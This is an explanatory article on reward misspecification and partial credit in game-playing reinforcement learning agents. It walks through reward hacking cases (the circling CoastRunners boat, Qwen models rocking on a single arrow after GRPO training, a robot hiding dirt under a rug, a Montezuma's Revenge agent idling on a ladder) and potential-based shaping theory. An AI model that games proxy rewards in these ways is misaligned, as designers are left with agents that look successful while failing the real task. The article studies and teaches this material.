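# Partial-credit rewards and proxy misspecification in game-playing agents

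## Goals, rewards and partial credit in games

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards based on the results, and gradually shifts toward behaviour that earned higher rewards. Researchers have long tested the method on games, because a program can easily play them thousands of times and most games have a clear notion of winning. But a beginner often wins too rarely to learn from wins alone, so designers tend to give the agent partial credit, which is reward for lesser achievements such as points, captured pieces or correct letters. Partial credit is a proxy for winning, and an agent can sometimes earn more of it by playing worse.

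### A maze and its vocabulary

A small maze illustrates the terms. The agent starts on one square, steps to a neighbouring square each turn, and wins by getting out. Its current square is the *state*. In a richer game, the state includes everything that affects what can happen next, such as the position of every piece. Each step is a *move*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing moves, usually a probability for each move in each state, such as going left half the time and right half the time at a given junction. A *reward* is the number the agent receives after a move, and the *reward function* is the rule that produces it. In this maze, the reward is 1 for leaving through the exit and 0 for every other move.

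The agent tries to maximise the *return*, which is the total reward over the rest of the game and not just the next payment. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of how these methods apply to language models, give the standard formula:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the move at time $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an exit three steps away gives a return of $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and an exit ten steps away gives about 0.39. With $\gamma = 1$, both give 1, so the agent gains nothing by exiting sooner. According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all language model training uses $\gamma = 1$, so if speed matters in a game, the designer has to reward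 it some other way.

*Value* is the return the agent can expect from a state if it goes on playing in a given way. If the left path from the junction reaches the exit in three steps and the right path in ten, and the policy takes each half the time, the junction has a value of about 0.60, even though its reward is zero. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) treat this distinction between reward and value as one between ends and means. The square beside the exit is worth reaching only because it leads to the exit. They also observe that designers often attach reward to means to speed up learning. Partial credit is usually a reward of this kind.

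### The objective and the reward

The *true objective* is what the designer wants from play. In the maze, that might be to get out quickly. Without discounting, the reward function above does not reward speed, since a player who wanders for an hour and a player who walks straight out both finish with 1. This mismatch between the reward function and the true objective is called *reward misspecification*. The wandering player has no incentive to get out faster, even though it has not exploited the reward function. Subtracting one point for every step would provide that incentive.

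*Reward hacking* occurs when an agent raises its *proxy reward*, the reward function that the designer uses in place of the true objective, while its success on the true objective falls. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a LessWrong post about a small language model that plays the word-guessing game Wordle, sorts training results by the proxy score and a separate score for real success. The policy is faithful if both scores rise, merely bad if both fall, and hacking if the proxy rises while real success falls. Real success can also rise while the proxy falls, when a misspecified reward penalises good play, though the post describes this as less common. Misspecification need not lead to hacking. Seven training runs used rewards that were deliberately flawed from the start, and none produced a hacking policy that lasted to the end of training.

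When hacking does occur, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, put it down to the way the designer specified the task and not to a defect in the learning algorithm. One of their examples involves a robot arm that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm earned it by flipping the block upside down. For someone who only wants to know how well an algorithm maximises a given number, that counts as a success. Krakovna and colleagues add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit where a poorer one would miss it, so a reward that caused no trouble with a weak agent may cause trouble with a strong one. (Theorists call a proxy *unhackable* only if no change of policy, within a stated set, raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.)

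### How the agents learn

All reinforcement learning compares what happened with some expectation, and makes moves that turned out better than expected more likely. Some methods estimate the value of every available move and pick the highest. Others adjust the policy's probabilities directly, and the two that dominate language-model training, by Yang and colleagues' account, are of this kind. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network to estimate value and uses that estimate as the yardstick. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the second network. The model attempts the same task several times, for example eight games of Wordle with the same secret word, and the group's own average becomes the yardstick. If the attempts earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of attempt $i$ is

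$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Training makes the moves of an attempt with a positive advantage more likely and the moves of an attempt with a negative one less likely. Take eight games with a single win, where a win pays 1 and a loss 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, which gives the win an advantage of 2.65 and each loss −0.38. GRPO also limits each update. It stops pushing a probability once the ratio of new to old has moved about 20% from where it began, as Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on such training, explains.

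A second restraint, the *KL penalty*, applies throughout the training run. It subtracts a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training objective. This divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the starting one. If a model first chose evenly between two moves and now picks one of them 90% of the time, the divergence for that choice is 0.37. At the coefficient of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is about 0.015. The penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, so it holds back a real improvement as much as an exploit. *LSPO* (2025) notes that DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, removes the penalty.

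Fine-tuning on a teacher's examples involves no reward. The teacher, which may be a person, a stronger model or a hand-written script, supplies situations and the moves it chose in them, and training raises the probability of those moves. This is usually called *distillation* when the teacher is another policy. The student picks up the teacher's habits, so a student trained on a script that plays for tile colours in Wordle will also play for tile colours, even if trial and error would not have taught it to.

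### Why designers pay for progress

When every attempt in a group earns the same reward, GRPO gives each attempt an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. *F-GRPO* (2026) points out that this happens both when all the attempts succeed and when all of them fail.

Suppose an agent wins 1 game in 1,000, plays in groups of eight, and earns a reward only for winning. The chance that a group contains no win at all is

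$$0.999^8 \approx 0.992$$

so about 99.2% of groups teach nothing. Roughly one group in 125 contains a win, which means a thousand games for each group that is any use. Bigger groups help less than one might hope. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question, and at that size nearly 94% of groups would still come up empty.

Verma describes a 32-billion-parameter model that trained on hard competition mathematics, with eight attempts per problem, and received zero reward on roughly 70% of its training steps. The run looked so broken that an order to stop it had already been drafted. But the average reward on the remaining steps was 0.48, and the model was learning steadily. An earlier run, on a task far beyond its model's ability, really was hopeless, with the reward staying at exactly zero for 156 steps.

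Some remedies leave the reward unchanged. The method in *DAPO* (2025) keeps sampling until the batch contains only tasks with mixed results. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that, with a fixed group size, attempts at the hardest tasks will almost always all get the same result, so the method discards those tasks and training shifts toward problems of medium difficulty. Another remedy is to start from a better player. In *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, the untrained model solved so few games that many groups contained no solution, and the author first fine-tuned it on the moves of a scripted teacher.

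Partial credit changes the reward itself. If the agent gets a small reward for getting near the maze's exit, eight failed attempts no longer all score the same. The attempt that came closest gets a positive advantage, so the agent can start learning long before its first win. Designers call this kind of reward *dense*, and one given only at the final outcome *sparse*.

Under GRPO, making partial credit small limits its influence only in groups that also contain a win, which are rare for a weak agent. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts with no wins, one earns 0.01 of partial credit and the others earn nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that attempt an advantage of 2.65, the same as a win would get among seven losses. Some versions add a tiny constant to the denominator, but this hardly changes the result here.

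### The warning about chess

In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise against rewarding partial progress. In their example, a chess program should earn reward only for winning. If it also earned reward for capturing pieces or controlling the centre, it might learn to capture pieces but lose the game. They argue that the reward should specify what the agent should achieve, but not how. Knowledge about how to play belongs in the agent's initial policy or its initial value estimates. Fine-tuning on a good teacher's games fits that advice, since it gives the agent knowledge of the game without changing the reward.

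The advice is harder to follow when there is no good teacher and wins are rare, and Sutton and Barto call sparse reward a daunting problem. But Yang and colleagues point out that sparse rewards are harder to hack, because each extra term in a reward gives the policy one more thing to exploit. Krakovna and colleagues note that partial credit can change which policy is best unless it is *potential-based*, meaning that each state has a score and the agent receives the change in score when it moves from one state to another. Their example of credit without this property comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent went in circles to hit the same targets repeatedly.

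### What to ask of a partial credit

Four questions help show whether partial credit will go wrong in a particular game: whether the agent can collect the credit more than once, how large the credit is compared with the reward for success, how credits from separate moves combine, and whether anyone measures success separately.

A very small reward can outweigh the reward for winning if the player can collect it repeatedly. Suppose the maze gives a reward of $c$ for every turn the player spends on the square beside the exit. Staying there for ever gives a return of $c/(1-\gamma)$, and leaving gives 1. Staying is therefore better when $c$ exceeds $1-\gamma$, which is a tenth of the reward for winning when $\gamma = 0.9$ and a hundredth when $\gamma = 0.99$. Marklund and colleagues prove that the outcome can be even worse in a three-state example, where the goal gives a large reward but is hard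 to revisit and the halfway state is easy to stay in. If the reward includes even a small share of each state's value, an agent that maximises it can get the lowest possible average true reward.

Credit that the agent can collect only once may still be too large relative to the reward for success, or may reward the wrong thing. Verma describes a common failure in mathematics training, where the designer gives a small reward for using the required answer format and a larger one for a correct answer. The model cannot yet solve the problems but can easily follow the format, so its format score climbs to the maximum while its accuracy stays near zero. Verma's fix is to reward the format only when the answer is correct. This works for formatting, but giving partial credit only for wins would defeat its purpose, because a group of lost games would again score all zeros. The designer therefore has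 to reward some play that did not win, and decide by how much.

Changing only the rule for combining credits, the *aggregation rule*, can reverse a ranking. Suppose one game ends in a win after three moves, each worth 0.5 in credit, and another lasts six moves worth 0.4 each. The slow game ranks higher by the sum, 2.4 to 1.5, but lower by the average or the minimum. A designer might also count only the latest move, so that length has no effect. Yang and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues on language models that earn credit for each step of their reasoning, which identified summing the credits as a main cause of hacking and showed that taking the minimum of the future rewards substantially reduced it.

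The training score alone can hide a decline in performance. Verma trained a search agent on a score that gave partial credit for answers overlapping the correct one. The score held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, a decline that only a separate count of exact answers revealed. Even a plain win rate can mislead in a game where speed is part of playing well. For that reason, *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* replaces the solve rate with a graded truth score, which gives more credit for faster solutions and none for failure. A policy can solve more games than its predecessor and still score lower on that measure if it takes more guesses to solve them.

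## A boat race and a bicycle: credit that can be collected repeatedly

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a motorboat racing video game. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), most people take the goal to be finishing quickly and, preferably, ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a boat raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

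The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets. Targets reappear after a boat knocks them over, and the agent learned to steer in a large circle, timed so that it hit all three just as they came back. Along the way it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Even so, its score averaged about 20% above that of human players. The score was also higher than a boat can get by completing the course in the normal way, so more training would not have fixed the behavior.

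Krakovna and colleagues describe the target points as partial credit toward finishing the race. But the points were already part of the game; OpenAI did not add them to help the agent learn. Human players mostly try to finish the race regardless of what the score rewards, whereas the score was the agent's only reward.

### When circling beats finishing

An invented example shows when an agent should prefer the lagoon. Suppose that finishing takes 20 moves, earns 100 points and ends the game. The boat can also circle near the start, where each lap takes 4 moves and earns 3 points on completion. Finishing earns 5 points per move and circling only 0.75, but the boat can finish only once.

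Without discounting, whether circling earns more than finishing depends on the length of the game. The circling boat has 99 points after 33 laps and 102 after 34, so circling earns more in any game of 136 moves or more. With a limit of 1,000 moves, it earns 750 points, compared with 100 for finishing. A designer who tested the reward in games of 100 moves would see the agent finish, and might then be surprised to see it circle in longer ones.

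An agent that can see the clock has a better plan than either. It circles for 980 moves, heads for the finish with 20 moves left, and collects 735 + 100 = 835 points. This agent finishes every race on the last allowed move, so someone who only counted finished races would not notice a problem.

Discounting changes the comparison. If the game has no time limit, the return from finishing is $100\gamma^{20}$, and the return from circling for ever is

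$$3\gamma^4 + 3\gamma^8 + 3\gamma^{12} + \dots = \frac{3\gamma^4}{1-\gamma^4}$$

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Return from finishing | Return from circling | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.1 | Circling |
| 0.9 | 12.2 | 5.7 | Finishing |
| 0.99 | 81.8 | 73.1 | Finishing |
| 0.995 | 90.5 | 148.1 | Circling |

Finishing is better than circling only when $\gamma$ lies between about 0.84 and 0.991. Above that range, the rewards from future laps add up to more than the reward for finishing. Below it, a finish 20 moves away is worth almost nothing, while the first lap's reward comes after four moves. A designer who sees the boat circling might therefore lower $\gamma$ to make distant laps count for less, but lower it so far that the boat circles because the finish is discounted too heavily.

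### A boat race on a grid

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a miniature version of CoastRunners in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The boat moves around a ring of eight squares, four of which have arrows pointing clockwise. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 3 for entering an arrow square in the direction of its arrow. A game lasts 100 moves. A separate measure, hidden from the agent, records clockwise movement minus counter-clockwise movement.

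A lap takes eight moves and passes four arrows, which gives 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points, or half a point per move. Stepping onto one arrow square and back off it takes two moves and gives 3 − 2 = 1 point, which is the same rate. Only the hidden measure distinguishes racing from moving back and forth. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, and both learned to move back and forth instead of racing.

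This is a weaker incentive than the one in CoastRunners, where circling earned strictly more reward. In the gridworld, the agent learns to dither because dithering is easier to find. An agent that tries moves at random will step on and off an arrow long before it completes a lap, and completing laps would then earn it no extra reward.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, repeated the race with language models, which received a text map and a list of moves but no description of the goal. They trained four models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO. Before training, the models did badly on both measures. Afterwards, all four rocked back and forth on a single arrow. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached about 22 points on the visible reward and ended near zero on the hidden measure, where a boat that keeps lapping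 scores about 50. (The largest model's run stopped before it had fully converged.)

Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure of exploration, because the models find the nearby reward at once and never try a full lap. Judging by their figures, trying one might not have helped much, since GRPO can favour laps only to the extent that they earn more than the other attempts in the group. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, sailed laps without any training on the task and scored 48.4 on the hidden measure, but its visible reward was 24.1, only about two points more than the trained models earned without completing laps.

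Telling a model the goal helped only partly. Another large model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored −9.1 on the hidden measure with no stated goal and 22.0 when the prompt told it to complete laps. That is still less than half the score of the model that completed laps with no instructions.

Discounting also matters in this race. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) trained small networks on the same track with $\gamma = 0.9$. Under heavier discounting, the agent gave no credit to the arrow square it was heading for and failed to learn the loop.

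### A bicycle and a footballer

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first, they rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for heading away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage from their paper that Klassen (2016) quotes in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

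If the goal is far away, an agent riding in a circle gets closer to it for half of each lap and further away for the other half. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, it gets 40 metres closer and then 40 metres further away. The agent was rewarded for getting closer but was not penalised for moving away, so each lap earned as much reward as 40 metres of real progress.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a similar example, a robot footballer whose true objective is to score goals. Its designer adds a reward for getting the ball, which seems sensible, since a player without the ball cannot score. But the robot can touch the ball many times in the course of a game, and the accumulated reward for touching it eclipses the reward for scoring. (In Wordle, a reward that sums tile credit over guesses has a similar weakness, because a letter already in place can earn credit again on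 every later guess.)

The circling boat, the bicycle and the footballer all return to an earlier situation and are rewarded again for reaching it. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known failures of this sort to the form of the added reward and worked out which form avoids them.

Klassen illustrates the idea with a short row of states leading to a goal worth 100 points, where every move loses 1 point. The designer adds a bonus of 3 points for each move toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point on every round trip and can repeat it forever. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each step back, a round trip yields 2 − 4 = −2 points, the same as before the bonus was added.

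### Paying for the change in position

The general method is potential-based shaping. If $\Phi(s)$ is the score, or potential, that the designer gives to state $s$, a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns the ordinary reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see what these payments add up to, take a game that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. The payment for the move at time $t$ counts towards the return with weight $\gamma^t$, so the total is

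$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\big[\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\big]$$

Every state between the first and the last appears twice in this sum. State $s_1$, for example, contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ when the agent arrives and $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ when it leaves. These pairs cancel (mathematicians call such a sum *telescoping*), which leaves

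$$\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The route between the two ends has dropped out.

Suppose we replace the 3 points per lap in the invented boat race with a potential that rises by 5 points for each move of progress along the course. The potential is 0 at the start, 95 at the last position before the finish and, for a reason explained below, 0 again at the finish. Without discounting, a lap of two moves forward and two moves back earns +5, +5, −5 and −5, so the boat gains nothing from one lap or from 250. A boat that finishes collects 95 points of partial credit on the way, loses them on the last move, and keeps the 100 points for finishing. Finishing therefore earns 100 points more than doing laps, however long the game lasts.

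With discounting, the agent still gains no more from the shaping by circling than by finishing, even though the shaping rewards for a single lap can have a positive total. For a lap that begins and ends at a potential of 10, they total $10(\gamma^4 - 1)$, or about −0.39 when $\gamma = 0.99$. If that potential is −10, they total about +0.39. But only the comparison between whole games matters. For a boat that circles forever, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, so its shaping rewards total $-\Phi(s_0)$. A boat that finishes at a potential of zero receives the same total.

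The $\gamma$ in the formula is easy to forget. If the agent discounts its rewards but the designer gives the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, a step that earns 5 points and a step back that loses 5 no longer cancel, because the loss comes later and counts for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, rocking back and forth forever is then worth about 2.5 points. That is small next to a prize of 100, but if the prize were far enough away, the agent could do better by rocking than by going for it.

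Shaping of this kind would not have fixed CoastRunners by itself. In the invented race, the boat got 100 points for finishing, and the potential did not change that, but the score in CoastRunners comes from the targets. If OpenAI had used only a potential as the reward, every game would have had the same total apart from a constant, and the agent would have had no reason to race or do anything else.

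The gridworld shows this more clearly. Leike and colleagues observe that its reward is not potential-based, and a reward based on a potential for each square would stop the boat from gaining reward by moving back and forth. But a full lap also ends on the square where it began, so the potential would cancel over full laps too. Only the penalty of 1 per move would remain, and it is the same however the boat moves, so the designer would still have to reward laps.

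### What the 1999 theorem guarantees

The original game $M$ has reward $R$, and the same game with shaping added, $M'$, has reward $R + F$. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher expected return from any state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that if $F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for some potential $\Phi$, then $M$ and $M'$ have the same optimal policies.

The proof, as Klassen presents it, uses a quantity written $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the expected return from making move $a$ in state $s$ and playing optimally afterwards. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best move in the next state:

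$$Q^*_M(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*_M(s',a')\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the states $s'$ that the move might lead to. Now subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the brackets and take it away again:

$$Q^*_M(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*_M(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\big]$$

The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward, $R + F$. The equation therefore has the form that defines optimal play in the shaped game, with $Q^*_M - \Phi$ in the place of $Q^*$. Hence

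$$Q^*_{M'}(s,a) = Q^*_M(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

In any given state, shaping lowers the figure for every move by the same amount, so the best move stays the best.

The same identity holds for any fixed policy. A policy that falls 2 points short of the optimum in the original game falls exactly 2 points short in the shaped one. This is useful because real agents rarely reach the optimum.

The theorem requires that the game have finitely many states and moves, and that what happens next depend only on the current state and move. The potential must depend only on the state, and $F$ must use the same discount factor as the game. If $\gamma = 1$, every policy must also be certain to reach a state that it can never leave and that gives no further reward. An undiscounted boat race without a time limit fails this last condition because a boat could circle forever. Adding a time limit satisfies the condition,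 provided that the state includes the clock.

Conversely, an added reward that does not have the potential-based form may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the game. Such rewards do not mislead in every game. In the invented race, 3 points per lap did no harm at $\gamma = 0.9$, but the designer had to know the lengths of the course and the lap to be sure of that. A potential-based reward does not require this calculation.

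### When the game ends

After the sum telescopes, one term, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, still depends on how the agent plays. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this term can break the guarantee in games that end.

His example has two final states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent starts at a potential of 0, one move from either. With shaping, the first state is worth $1000\gamma$ and the second $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever $\gamma$ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the two states are worth 900 and 109.

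The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a game stops. It is not enough to cancel the shaping payment on the last move, because the agent could already have collected a misleading difference on the move before. Setting the final potential to zero makes the agent repay whatever potential it has built up. (Without discounting, any constant will do, as long as all endings share it.)

A time limit counts as an ending. Suppose the designer of the boat race gives 10 points of potential per move of progress instead of 5, and forgets to take the potential back when time runs out. A boat that waits just short of the finish until then keeps 190 points, while a boat that finishes has 100. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the time limit, the waiting boat ends with 0 points.

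Under this condition, shaping does not change GRPO's advantages when $\gamma = 1$, as is usual in language-model training. GRPO compares whole attempts by their total reward, and every attempt in a group starts from the same state. If the potential is zero at the end, the shaping rewards in each attempt add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which shifts every total in the group by the same amount. GRPO cancels this shift by subtracting the group average, so eight failed attempts that tied without shaping still tie with it.

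Potential-based shaping can therefore help only a method that gives credit to individual moves, such as one that learns the value of each state. Leaving the final potential in place breaks the ties, because attempts that end closer to the finish then score higher. The agent still cannot gain by going in circles, but it may learn to end in a promising position rather than win.

### No promise of speed

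Designers use shaping to make learning faster, but the theorem doesn't cover learning speed. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows why shaping can speed up learning. It considers Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return for each move in each state. After every move, Q-learning corrects the relevant entry by a fraction of the gap between the old estimate and a new one based on the reward received and the state reached.

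Wiewiora compares two learners of this kind. One receives shaping rewards, and the other receives none but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every entry for state $s$ in its table. Wiewiora proves that if both go through the same sequence of moves and environment rewards, every correction to the first table equals the matching correction to the second. The tables therefore always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for all the moves in a state. An agent that chooses moves by comparing their entries, as nearly all the usual methods do, will act identically with either table.

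So Wiewiora's result means that, for a tabular learner, potential-based shaping is equivalent to setting the initial estimates of how good each state is. Sutton and Barto recommended putting knowledge of the game into these estimates and leaving the reward alone. Wiewiora suggests that designers of tabular learners simply do this instead of shaping.

Good guesses help. Ng, Harada and Russell tested a grid in which a move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction, so that a step gained roughly 0.8 squares towards the goal. They set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which estimates the return at a cost of 1 per step, and they report that such potentials can substantially shorten learning. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state under optimal play. (Paying that value as a reward on every visit, instead of paying the change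 in it, is the mistake that Marklund and colleagues analyse.)

Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that, in tasks where the agent must reach a goal, the time it needs to get there even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and moves if the initial values are too low. If the values are too high and the game has no element of chance, that time grows only polynomially. A potential that undervalues useful states can therefore leave the agent worse off than no shaping at all, even though the optimal policy is the same in both cases.

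The theorem also doesn't cover how an agent behaves before it has finished learning. Suppose the boat's potential measures straight-line distance to the finish, and a sea wall stands in the way. The best route around the wall is still the best under shaping, but the agent's early estimates follow the potential, so it will steer into the wall until enough failed attempts have corrected them. If training stops before then, the boat will still push against the wall.

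### A cleaning robot with a rug

Potential-based shaping preserves whatever behaviour the underlying reward favours, even if that behaviour exploits a loophole. For CoastRunners, OpenAI suggested other remedies. The agent could learn from demonstrations, since nearly all human players would try to finish the course. People could evaluate the agent's attempts, and a very small amount of feedback might have been enough. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a racing game is usually to finish, although OpenAI warned that the agent could carry over the wrong lesson.

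In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tested adding potential-based shaping to a flawed proxy, then tried a remedy. A robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, where four are dirty and one holds a disposal bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The true objective is the number of units delivered to the bin. The proxy is a sensor's count of squares that do not look dirty, which rises by one when the robot covers a dirty square or picks up its dirt. The count starts at 20 and can reach 24.

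Tests of two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts confirmed the gap between sensor score and deliveries. One policy covered all the dirt and averaged a sensor score of 24.0 with no deliveries. The other delivered dirt as intended and averaged a score of 23.9 with 3.6 deliveries.

Osei then trained an agent on the change in the sensor's count, with potential-based shaping for moving towards the nearest dirt or the bin. After 500 games of 40 moves each, the agent's final policy covered two squares and delivered nothing. The robot cannot collect this credit twice, because a covered square stays covered. The proxy is free of the loop that ruined the boat race, and the agent exploited it anyway. The shaping did nothing to prevent this, since it was designed to leave the best policy for the sensor unchanged. (Strictly, with games that stop after 40 moves, even that much requires a final potential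 of zero.)

The remedy subtracts 2 from the reward each time the robot covers dirt, and another 2 if it is still carrying dirt when the game ends. Covering a square now gives a net reward of 1 − 2 = −1, while delivering its dirt still gives +1. Osei also gave the agent 20 recorded games of honest cleaning, which supplied half of every training batch.

| Final policy | Sensor count | Units delivered | Squares covered |
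|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| Trained with penalty and demonstrations | 23 | 2 | 0 |

A final count of 23 is a gain of 3 from the starting count of 20, but Osei's accounts list a gain of only 2 for the first agent, which matches the two covered squares. The accounts also list a cost of 1 for the second agent, although Osei describes it as free of abandoned dirt. Since it covered nothing, it must have been carrying one unit when time ran out.

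It is also hard to tell how much the penalty contributed. The second agent had the demonstrations and trained for 800 games, compared with 500 for the first. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the agent's memory, and its deliveries fell back towards the first agent's level even though the penalty was still in force. That suggests much of the improvement came from the demonstrations. Osei trained and tested both agents on a single layout and does not claim that the remedy transfers to others.

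The most interesting part of the study is an identity. In this grid, every unit of dirt that raises the sensor's count ends up delivered, covered or still in the robot's hold. The first outcome adds one to the true score and the other two add one to the cost, so over a whole game

$$\text{gain in proxy} = \text{units delivered} + \text{cost}$$

Osei concludes from this that if some mechanism stopped the game, or blocked the offending moves, once the cost reached a fixed limit $K$, the number of deliveries could never fall more than $K$ below the gain in the proxy. The experiments did not include such a limit.

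The identity also shows how much the designer must know for the remedy to work. With a penalty of 1 instead of 2, the proxy minus the penalty would equal the number of units delivered, which is the true objective. The agent never observed that number in training, but the designer had to know every way of raising the count without cleaning. A designer who can specify the full penalty in this grid could have rewarded deliveries directly. In CoastRunners, the equivalent would have been a penalty for circling in the lagoon, which OpenAI learned about from the agent's behavior.

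## Montezuma's Revenge: rewarding the approach to a goal as if it were the goal

For CoastRunners, OpenAI had suggested having people evaluate the agent's attempts instead of relying on the game's score. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested a version of this idea on nine Atari games. The agents never saw the score and trained on a reward learned from judgements of their play. They played Pong and Enduro better than humans. But in Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on one of these learned rewards climbed a ladder that leads to a key and stayed at the top, where the game gave it no points.

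### A reward learned from short clips

Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge. To reach the first key, the player has to go down a rope, jump over a skull and climb a ladder, as OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* describes.

Ibarz and colleagues started each agent off by having it imitate recordings of an expert player. After that, the agent's reward came from a *reward model*, a neural network that looks at the screen and predicts a reward for each step. An annotator taught the reward model by comparing pairs of clips, each 25 steps or about 1.7 seconds long, and choosing the better one or calling them equal. If the predicted rewards add up to $S_1$ over one clip and $S_2$ over the other, the model's probability that the annotator prefers the first is

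$$P = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}}$$

With sums of 2 and 1, for example, the probability is 73%. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities fit the annotator's choices as well as possible.

A full run lasted 50 million steps and used 6,800 comparisons between clips of the agent's play, 500 at the start and the rest spread over the run. The clips covered less than 1% of that play. In most runs the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with more game points, which let the researchers run many experiments cheaply. In some runs the annotators were human contractors, and the researchers told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip.

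The game score was the separate measure of success. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents given a full set of labels from the program scored about 3,000 points. The same learning algorithm scored 4,640 when trained on the game score itself, and the expert's recorded games averaged 33,220.

### The ladder and the window

Ibarz and colleagues then took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and used each to train a new agent from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, even though their reward models were fully trained from the beginning. They did much worse in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero. The predicted reward rose during training while the game score collapsed.

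Marklund and colleagues describe two of these agents. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent stayed on the top rung of the ladder indefinitely. In Private Eye, a suspect was hiding behind a window, and the agent moved left and right below it instead of jumping up to catch him. It sometimes jumped but missed.

Ibarz and colleagues attribute the hacking to imprecise timing. A label records that one clip was better than another, but not which of its 25 steps made it better. If most clips that show the agent near the top of the ladder end with it getting the key, the reward model can predict the labels well even if it gives the reward slightly too early. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, describes the model in Montezuma's Revenge as giving a reward too early, for an action that seems to lead to the key but doesn't.

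An agent that goes on to take the key gains nothing from being rewarded early. When Ibarz and colleagues compared learned and true rewards for trained agents, the two matched more closely over 1,000 steps than over 25, because a reward that comes a second early still falls within the longer period. But a new agent can collect the early reward and never take the key. Close agreement on one agent's play is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward is safe for training another.

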